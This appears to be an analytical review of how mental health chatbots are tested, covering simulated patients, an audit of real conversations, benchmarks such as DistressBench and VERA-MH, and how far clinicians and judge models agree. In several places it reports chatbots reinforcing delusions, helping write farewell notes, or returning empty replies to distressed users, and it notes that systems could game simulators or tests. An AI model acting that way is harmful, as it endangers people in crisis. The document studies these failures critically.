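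The researchers compared SimAI with three other patient simulators. Each played 45 patients four times, from profiles of only two to five sentences. SimAI's patients varied most, both in what they wrote and in how they behaved. Their answers scored 0.392 for variety, measured as the distance in meaning between each answer and the one most similar to it, and their behaviour scored 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 rated SimAI's faithfulness to the profiles at 0.941, slightly below two of the other simulators (0.994 and 0.972).

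The graph accounts for only part of this variety. The same base model, given a profile but no graph, already scored 0.33 for variety of meaning and 0.94 for variety of behaviour. Nobody measured how much real patients with the same short description differ from one another, so SimAI's patients could vary too much or too little to be realistic.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees then interviewed all four simulators for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Each participant wrote a profile for a condition they knew how to treat.

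| Rating, out of 5 | SimAI | Best other simulator, where it scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 4.60 | |
| Resemblance to a patient | 4.47 | |
| Readiness for training | 4.40 | |
| Would recommend to novices | 4.20 | |
| Consistency of role | 3.87 | 4.47 |
| Challenge to the counsellor | 3.63 | 3.90 |

Participants liked the short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure", that SimAI gave when simulating a severely depressed patient. The lower rating for consistency may result from greater variety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that seeming realistic does not show that the graph captures what drives real patients, or that practising on SimAI makes anyone a better clinician.

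They also used 42 of SimAI's patients to test three chatbots for replies that could worsen psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, as it had in the earlier tests by Nicholls and colleagues. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but with three chatbots, a random ranking would put the same one first a third of the time.

### Scripts from real cases

A simulator can also start from real cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 reported cases in which people came to serious harm after using chatbots, involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, the researchers at MIT and their colleagues recorded what the chatbot had done and what followed. GPT-5 then wrote 120 variations of each case with users of different ages, genders and incomes,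 making 2,160 scenarios.

GPT-5 also wrote all the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. The researchers sent them one at a time to four chatbots, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classified each reply. It classified 53 per cent of the replies after the opening messages as improving the situation, 37 per cent as worsening it and 10 per cent as making no difference. The share of helpful replies ranged from 87 per cent for GPT-5 to 26 per cent for Euryale, a model that people often use for role-play.

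One GPT model wrote the users' messages, another judged the replies, and GPT-5 scored best. The result may still be right, but the researchers could have checked for bias toward GPT models by using a judge from another company. The judge also read a description of each scenario that included the expected harmful outcome, which could have made ambiguous replies look worse.

The chatbots handled later stages better than early ones. Excluding neutral replies, the share of helpful replies rose from 52 per cent at the first stage to 65 per cent at the fourth. In SIM-VAIL, by contrast, replies got worse as conversations went on. The two results are compatible because the scripted users show clearer signs of a crisis with each stage, which makes the danger easier to recognise, while SIM-VAIL's users keep pressing for a harmful reply. A finding that chatbots get better or worse over a conversation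 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the user was doing.

Elderly users had 23.5 per cent lower odds of a helpful reply than other adults. Chatbots may treat elderly users worse, or GPT-5 may have written harder scenarios for them. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to change only the user's age in each message.

A more basic limit of the scripts is that the user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies. Even if the chatbot talks the user into calling a friend, the user's next message continues the decline. The test can measure how a chatbot responds to a deteriorating user, but not whether a better reply would have prevented the decline.

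### Patients who change after each reply

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, use simulated patients who react to the conversation. They argue that experts who role-play patients cannot reveal this kind of harm, because the conversation does not really affect the experts. The 15 simulated patients all have alcohol use disorder and differ in severity, background and readiness to change.

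Gemini 2.5 Pro plays each patient. When a message arrives, it interprets the message in light of the patient's beliefs and updates ten ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence. It then explains why the ratings changed, chooses how the patient copes and writes the patient's reply. For example, a hopeless patient may take advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand and become more hopeless. After the session, a model writes a diary of the patient's following week and determines which of ten kinds of adverse outcome occurred, such as shame, relapse or suicide.

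The researchers compared four chatbots with a US government booklet about drinking, which the simulated patients read in instalments. Two of the chatbots had detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Each condition had 30 courses of up to four weekly sessions. Every simulated patient quit after one session with another chatbot that was instructed to be harmful, so the framework can at least detect blatant mistreatment.

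| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Simulated suicides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 |
| Self-help booklet | 489 | 4 |

These totals are not believable as predictions about people. The table contains 13 suicides in 150 courses, or nearly 9 per cent within about a month. That is about five times the share that McHugh and colleagues found over nine years among people who had expressed suicidal thoughts. People with alcohol problems are at higher risk than most, but not enough to explain the difference. The booklet led to an average of 16 adverse outcomes per simulated reader in four weeks. The model was instructed to select plausible adverse events, which may have inflated the totals.

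Nine psychology professionals and students reviewed samples of the simulations and rated the diaries and adverse outcomes as the most realistic part, at 4.27 out of 5. They may be right about each story they read. A relapse after a humiliating session is plausible, but someone reading single stories cannot tell that relapses happen far too often across the whole set.

Another check was almost circular. The researchers assigned hopelessness levels to the simulated patients and included them in the model's instructions. The simulated patients then filled in standard questionnaires, and their hopelessness scores correlated at 0.97 with the assigned levels. This shows that Gemini can follow a description, but not that hopelessness changes in a real patient as it does in the simulation.

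If the totals were reliable, they would show that telling ChatGPT to act as a counsellor made it more harmful. The implausible result for the booklet is a good reason to treat this as a hypothesis. The simulated patient may deteriorate more when it receives information or questions than friendly conversation.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Data from deployed systems can help check the tests developers run before release. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, led the audit and employs four of the six researchers.

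They first ran Ash and six general-purpose models through published test sets. On one set about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2 per cent of Ash's replies contained potentially harmful content, compared with 18 to 52 per cent for the others. Nearly every model passed two older sets, so those sets were no longer informative.

For the audit, a language model screened each real conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety detector had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had itself provided crisis resources in 77 of these. The remaining three, 0.38 per cent of the flagged conversations, were failures, and all involved self-harm.

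Failures were much rarer in the audit than on the test set, but the two rates measure different things. The test set counted harmful content in replies to difficult questions, while the audit counted conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. A reply can include a crisis line number and still be cold or agree with a delusion. The test set also examined the model alone, while real users were also protected by the safety detector. Because the test set used prepared prompts rather than simulated users who respond, comparing it with the audit cannot show how much a simulator such as SIM-VAIL overstates the danger.

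In one of the three failures, Ash gave no crisis resources, but the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to it. The user's account doesn't prove that Ash helped, but it is some evidence about the outcome, which a count of crisis line numbers doesn't measure.

The language model that flagged conversations could also have missed some. Clinicians therefore read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with signs of risk, all of which had received crisis resources. From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5 per cent. That sounds safer than it is, because about 99 per cent of the conversations contained no sign of risk and so offered no chance to fail. With only six chances, the random sample is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent among users at risk:

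(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.39

The larger review suggests the true rate is much lower. But that conclusion depends on the language model having flagged most of the dangerous conversations, and the random sample is too small to show that it did. The audit also covers only users who agreed to share their data, and people with the most to hide may be less likely to agree.

Even so, the real conversations contained things that a simulated user is unlikely to produce unless a test writer thinks to include them. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The safety detector missed the coded messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly from the earlier conversation and offered crisis resources.

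### What a simulated decline can show

Simulation appears to solve the main problem in measuring causal effects. Researchers can return a simulated user to the same moment, change one reply and compare what follows, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did. Nobody can do this with a person. But the comparison gives the effect on the simulated user:

next simulated state = g(simulated state, reply)

The function g comes from the language model's training and instructions, while f, the corresponding function for a real person, is unknown. If a simulated patient becomes hopeless after a reply, this shows that the model predicts hopelessness, perhaps because similar stories in its training data end that way. A real person may also be affected by events outside the conversation, such as a bad night's sleep or a call from a sister, which don't happen to the model.

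A model trained on ordinary conversations might play an anxious user who calms down when reassured. One trained on clinical case reports might play a user whose anxiety returns the next day, because clinicians write about that pattern. Developers would choose different chatbots depending on which simulator they used. Running either simulator a million times would make its results more precise but would not show which one matches real people.

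This objection matters less when researchers are only looking for failures. Steenstra and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reinforces a simulated patient's delusion could do the same with a real patient, even if the simulation is unrealistic. In one of their conversations, a simulated patient compared depression to a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot kept discussing ways through the tunnels until the patient no longer claimed to have a self. The chatbot's replies were real outputs and clearly bad, so a developer should not need a clinical trial before fixing them.

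The argument depends on whether a person could plausibly write the messages that led to the failure. One reviewer described some of the simulated sessions as two AIs stuck in a loop. A real patient might have closed the app after the second remark about tunnels. Even then, the chatbot's weakness would be worth fixing, but not necessarily before one that appears in ordinary conversations.

Comparing chatbots requires a more accurate simulator. A simulator that exaggerates distress can still rank chatbots correctly if it exaggerates equally for all of them. But if it reacts badly to long replies and real people do not, it will penalise a chatbot that writes at length. Training a chatbot against the simulator would make the problem worse. Li and colleagues warn that a system could then adapt to the simulator's quirks instead of to human needs, much as a chatbot trained on ratings adapts to whatever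 people approve of.

### Data that could validate a simulator

In most checks so far, experts judge whether a simulated user seems real. A better test is whether the simulator correctly predicts something its makers have not yet seen. Researchers could give it the first half of conversations donated by real users and compare its continuations with the real second halves. They could compare how often real and simulated users leave, change the subject, contradict the chatbot or reveal a new risk.

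Running Mehta and colleagues' analysis on simulated conversations would also show whether simulated users are easier to influence than the 19 real ones were. This would be a useful check on simulations of delusional loops, though those 19 people are not representative of users in general.

Matching real conversations is still not enough, because a simulator might imitate how people write without predicting what helps them. For that, researchers need randomised trials in which people receive different chatbots or replies and report how they are doing later. They could simulate each trial before its results are known and then compare the two across many trials:

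observed effect = a + b × predicted effect

A well-calibrated simulator would have *a* near 0 and *b* near 1. If *b* were 0.3, the simulator would exaggerate differences about threefold but could still help developers choose between chatbots. If *b* were near 0, its predictions would be useless for that purpose. In a test based on the University of British Columbia experiment, for example, a simulator would have to predict both the better mood after each chat and the lack of any lasting benefit. But that result is public and could be in a model's training data, so the actual test would need unpublished trials.

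Researchers should also compare the rates of dropout, deterioration and crisis, which would have immediately flagged the 13 simulated suicides. Agreement on average would not be enough, because a simulator might be accurate for mildly anxious students but wrong about people with mania.

Simulated users will be hardest to validate when they stand in for people in a crisis, which is also when simulation is most useful. Researchers can ethically assign one of two acceptable replies at random to someone who is worried about an exam, but they cannot do the same with a dangerous reply to someone who is suicidal. They would have to assume that a simulator that predicts mild effects correctly also predicts severe ones, and check its predictions against records of real crises. Those records don't show what would have happened if the person had received a different reply.

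## How do current chatbots score, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most published scores for chatbots come from simulated users or prepared messages, so they are poor evidence of how often real people come to harm. They are more useful for comparing models with each other and with earlier versions, as long as readers know the scoring criteria.

An audit at Brown University with seven peer counsellors and three psychologists identified 15 ethical risks in language models acting as counsellors. It covered older models, so it is more useful as a checklist for testing newer models than as evidence of how they behave.

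### Improvements since GPT-4o

In August 2026 Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Eight developers had released these variants between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the effects of the rest are less clear.

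The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users find human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the newest models vary so widely, a user's choice of chatbot still matters a good deal. Digital Trends reports that Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

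Many of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still write a story about a suicide when details suggest it is about the user, and some help with farewell notes to relatives. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), single replies increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour, for instance when a chatbot urges the user to seek support and then writes the requested text. A test that only checked for a crisis line number would pass such a reply. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so it can record both.

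OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most testers use. The apps showed banners pointing to sources of help, but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer interfaces. Transluce could test older models only through developer interfaces, so GPT-4o may have behaved differently in the app that people used at the time.

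Such access depends on the goodwill of the companies being tested. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with them, along with the transcripts, user profiles and scoring guides, so outsiders can at least check how it reached its results.

### What DistressBench measures

In October 2026 Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work or worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, and each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria. A clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is:

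score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric asks the chatbot to recognise the user's despair (weight 10), name a crisis line (15), suggest a way to get through the next hour (10) and mention that it is not a therapist (5). A reply that does only the first two scores 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5 per cent. (This rubric is invented.)

Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, scored highest at 88.4 per cent. The median model scored 71.4 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last at 41.2 per cent. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7 per cent, but the clinicians could see the rubric when they prepared them. The table shows the share of weighted criteria that models met in each of the seven areas.

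| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do well at avoiding bad replies but less well at taking useful steps. Their scores barely rose as the danger became more urgent, from 70.0 per cent when users were planning to harm themselves to 71.9 per cent when they were already acting. One model returned an empty reply in 34.2 per cent of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would give those empty replies good scores.

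### The 35 per cent figure

The best-known result from DistressBench is easy to misread. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* states that models detected distress but offered no useful resources in about 35 per cent of test conversations.

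Rein and colleagues measured something narrower. Among the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, the model missed at least one criterion for pointing to practical help in 12,824, or 35.3 per cent. A reply that named a general crisis line but left out the specific service the clinician wanted would count as a miss.

The researchers then examined a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations. In 94.5 per cent, the chatbot had offered some route to human help, and in 77 per cent it had named a crisis line or an emergency service. The 5.5 per cent with no route amount to about 2 per cent of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). In 12.5 per cent of the 200, the chatbot had offered a route earlier but left it out of its final reply, the only one that counted towards the score.

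The number of criteria also affects the result. If a rubric had three criteria for practical help and a model met each one 85 per cent of the time, it would miss at least one in 39 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.85³), assuming the misses are independent. In this invented example, the model is fairly reliable on each criterion but still looks poor on this measure.

The differences between models are more informative than the overall figure. The best model missed a criterion for practical help in 15.9 per cent of the conversations it recognised as a crisis, and the worst in 69.6 per cent. Bentley and colleagues, cited by Rein and colleagues, used different conversations and a different rubric and also found that models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it.

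### Why the ranking needs caution

Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the model with the longest replies fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a good safety plan takes space. But the rubrics do not limit length, and a person in acute distress may not read 747 words.

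The disclaimer scores partly reflect how the researchers built the test. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes and was instructed to include a disclaimer criterion for every conversation. Clinicians then reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own, but kept the disclaimer criteria. Some researchers think that reminding lonely users they are talking to a machine can hurt them, so a low disclaimer score is not clearly a failing.

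Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places as well as the last. An independent group should repeat the test because of this commercial connection, though a second panel of judging models, which shared no members with the first, produced almost the same ranking.

### How VERA-MH turns a conversation into a score

In DistressBench, the user's messages are the same whatever the chatbot replies. VERA-MH, a three-step test of how safely chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses a simulated user who reacts to the chatbot's replies. Its developers include Adam Chekroud, president of the mental health company Spring Health.

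1. A language model plays a person whom clinicians have described in advance, and talks to the chatbot over several exchanges.
2. Another model reads the transcript and grades it against a clinical rubric, which reflects good practice in suicide prevention and is the same for every conversation.
3. A program combines the grades from many conversations into a report card for the chatbot.

A reactive user can show whether the chatbot asks the right questions. Suppose a simulated man mentions only that he is sleeping badly, and will admit to suicidal thoughts only if asked directly. A chatbot that offers sleep tips instead of asking will miss this danger, and the judging model can mark that as a failure to explore the risk. With fixed messages, whether the man revealed the thoughts would not depend on what the chatbot asked.

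DistressBench uses separate rubrics, which can specify that a frightened teenager needs something different from a widower. A single rubric can't do this, though it makes results easy to compare across users. Separate rubrics also make the total score harder to interpret. A chatbot that scores 80 per cent may have left out a disclaimer in one conversation and ignored a suicide plan in another.

Chekroud argues in Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* that clinicians must meet clear standards designed to prevent harm and that AI needs similar ones. VERA-MH could support such a standard for suicide risk. It measures safety, not whether a chatbot helps people get better, so a high score would not justify recommending the chatbot as a treatment.

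### Tests beyond suicide risk

A chatbot that gave every user a crisis line number could do well on tests in which every user is at risk. *K-Bench* (2026) helps address this by including users who show no risk among its 200 cases, alongside cases of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Only cases without risk can reveal false alarms, which make up most alarms when danger is rare. *K-Bench* covers 33 models in 125 configurations, with conversations of up to 20 turns.

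Chatbots that handle suicide risk well can do worse on other problems. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) reports that every model scored lower in conversations about eating disorders, where the warning signs were subtler, than in those about suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score on suicide risk, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. mpathic works with leading AI developers, so its account is not fully independent.

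A broad average can hide these differences. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 26.8 per cent were about postpartum depression, 4.5 per cent were about suicidal crisis, and 0.9 per cent, or about three conversations, were about psychosis. A model could fail every psychosis conversation and lose less than one percentage point on the mental health average.

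*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers subjects well beyond mental health, including learning, privacy, relationships and physical safety. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Each measure describes one observable behaviour and classifies it as beneficial or harmful. For example, helping a student reason towards a solution counts as beneficial. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six per measure for each model.

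The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Emotional support was a common strength. The weakest area was learning and skill development, where models avoided the undesired behaviour only 16.3 per cent of the time. This could matter to people in distress if a chatbot that solves a student's problem for them would also write an anxious user's difficult messages instead of helping the user practise.

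ImpactBench measures how models behave with simulated users, not how they affect real people. It relies on previous research to link these behaviours to their effects on people, and that link is stronger for some of its 809 measures than for others.

### Developers' own figures

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, and the size of the improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 40 per cent of replies to 14 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

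The company's newer MentalHealthBench, published on 23 September 2026, is easier for outsiders to examine. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes its 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5 per cent are not acute, 18.2 per cent are highly serious and 28.3 per cent are emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel credit for a helpful one. A score that only adds points would be less suited to the mixed replies that Transluce found.

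OpenAI's researchers conclude that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results. This is sensible in product development, but it is not independent validation.

### What happens when clinicians disagree

All of these tests rely on clinicians to define a good reply. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a study in which three board-certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to synthetic messages about mental health. Agreement between the psychiatrists' ratings fell below acceptable levels and was worst for messages about suicide and self-harm. In interviews afterwards, the researchers traced the differences to the psychiatrists' priorities. Some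 put safety first, some put keeping the person engaged first, and some gave more weight to the person's culture.

Averaging their ratings hides these differences. In the table below, three psychiatrists with these approaches rate four replies to the same suicidal user on a scale of 1 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| Reply | Safety first | Engagement first | Culture first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
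| Urges an immediate call to a crisis line | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Keeps listening and asks more | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Looks for help in the user's community | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Does a little of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A developer who trained a chatbot on the average ratings would choose the last reply, even though it is nobody's favourite. Kiana Jafari, who led the study, warns that averaging steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all". The compromise may still be the wisest choice here, because no psychiatrist considers it bad. Averages are more dangerous when they hide a serious objection. Ratings of 6, 6 and 6 have the same average as ratings of 9, 8 and 1, but in the second case one expert thinks the reply could do real harm.

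Adding more raters would average out random errors, but the score would still depend on how many clinicians of each kind were on the panel. With two safety-first psychiatrists and one who puts engagement first, the same immediate referral would score 7 instead of 5. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, opinions were again almost evenly split.

The Stanford researchers want developers to disclose how well their raters agreed and which approach they followed. They also suggest modelling each approach separately, using each where it fits best, and treating disagreement as a sign that a human should review the case. Disclosure is easy and worthwhile. Choosing an approach for each user is harder because clinicians may also disagree about which one fits.

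### Why other tests report better agreement

Other tests report much better agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In ImpactBench, the majority of experts agreed with the judging model in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. The kappa of 0.667 implies that about 50 per cent agreement would be expected by chance.

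Chance agreement is high when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two clinicians each find a disclaimer in 5 per cent of replies. They would agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 93 per cent would give a kappa of only 0.26. In DistressBench, clinicians' kappa was 0.274 for disclaimers and 0.64 across all criteria.

That overall figure does not contradict the Stanford study, because the clinicians were answering narrower questions. Three psychiatrists can agree that a reply names a crisis line but disagree about whether it should. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians whether replies met criteria that another clinician had already chosen, which left out much of the disagreement about what counts as good care. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence linking the total score to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply is weak.

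Even narrow questions can be ambiguous. Clinicians agreed least often, 75.1 per cent of the time, on whether a reply recognised the crisis, because some expected it to name the distress and others accepted signs of understanding. When they labelled the safety of each turn in a conversation, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, so the researchers withdrew their analysis of how replies change from turn to turn. Attempts to identify the exact reply at which a conversation went wrong may be similarly unreliable.

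### Can models judge other models?

DistressBench's judges are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and the majority decides each criterion. The researchers chose this panel from 455 candidates because it best matched clinicians' labels. It agreed with individual clinicians slightly better (0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). A majority of three judges makes fewer random errors than a single person, so the higher agreement does not mean the panel is more expert.

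Llama 4 Maverick was a useful judge on this panel even though it scored lowest as a chatbot. Checking a reply against a written criterion is easier than working out what a distressed person needs, so the judges can apply a rubric well without being able to correct a bad one.

In another experiment, the researchers showed each model its own reply, which had missed a criterion, alongside one that met it. The models could apply the criteria behind 85 per cent of the lost points, by weight, when they saw the wording. Without it, they did not prefer the reply that met the criterion. When practical help was missing, they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4 per cent of their explanations. The models may have learned a poor idea of good support, or some of the criteria may be too demanding. Because clinicians themselves disagree about when to refer someone, a low score cannot show which explanation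 is right.

### Tests that developers can train on

Developers who train a chatbot on a test can raise its score without making it more helpful. If disclaimers carried a tenth of the weight in every conversation (an invented figure), adding a one-sentence disclaimer to every reply could raise the median model's DistressBench score by about nine points.

Rein and colleagues released half of their conversations and kept the other half private. If a model scores much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained on those conversations. But this comparison cannot detect behavior that earns points on both halves, such as adding a disclaimer. Outsiders also have to trust Scale AI to keep the private half secret and score every company's models the same way.

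Releasing everything, as Transluce has done with its transcripts and scoring guides, lets other researchers find mistakes but also lets developers train on the material. The best compromise is probably to publish old cases regularly and write new ones for the next round. Clinicians would need steady funding for this, and results from different rounds would be harder to compare.

### From an acceptable reply to a better outcome

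Even a secret test with perfect judges would measure only the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot names the right crisis line in a kind, clear message, the user may call, save the number for another night or close the app. DistressBench gives the same score in each case, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that its scores predict real harm.

Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said that people have contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots, but that it is still unclear how effective such recommendations are, according to UA.News. If Varadarajan and colleagues' null result for professional and crisis referrals holds up, a chatbot could gain many points for practical help without connecting more people with a human.

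Developers can fix a clear failure, such as a chatbot helping a user write a farewell note, even if it is rare. A difference between scores of 80 and 85 per cent is much less informative, particularly when longer replies could explain it.

### What a consumer rating would have to include

Researchers at ARIA's launch discussed a trustworthiness rating like those in *Consumer Reports*. Such ratings could help schools, health services and parents more than people in distress, who tend to use the chatbot they already have. Some consumer advice already exists, such as Common Sense Media's May 2026 review of therapy apps. A reliable rating would need at least the following information.

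| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact product, version and test date | Muse Spark 1.3 scored 3.5 points lower than version 1.2 on DistressBench |
| Separate results for each problem and age group | Models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk |
| Missed dangers and false alarms | Sending everyone to a crisis line would hide the false alarms |
| The worst failures as well as the average | A high average can include replies that endanger someone |
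| How far clinicians disagreed | A middling score can conceal an expert's serious objection |
| Evidence from trials with people | A good reply may have no lasting benefit |
| Data storage and alerts | Users need to know who may read or learn of what they write |
| Who paid for and ran the tests | Developers and their investors have an interest in the result |

To give each chatbot a single star rating, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a missed suicide risk relative to, say, poor privacy. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the weights, the benchmark and the user's age. Their "AI Nutrition Label" gives summary scores that readers can trace back to individual measures and transcripts. This is a better format than stars, although stars would be easier to read and few people will read the transcripts.

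The rating should also show where evidence is missing. If nobody has tested whether a chatbot improves people's mental health, that row of the label should read "not tested", and high marks for polite, cautious replies should not count in place of that evidence. A rating also needs an expiry date, because the developer may replace the model a week after the test.
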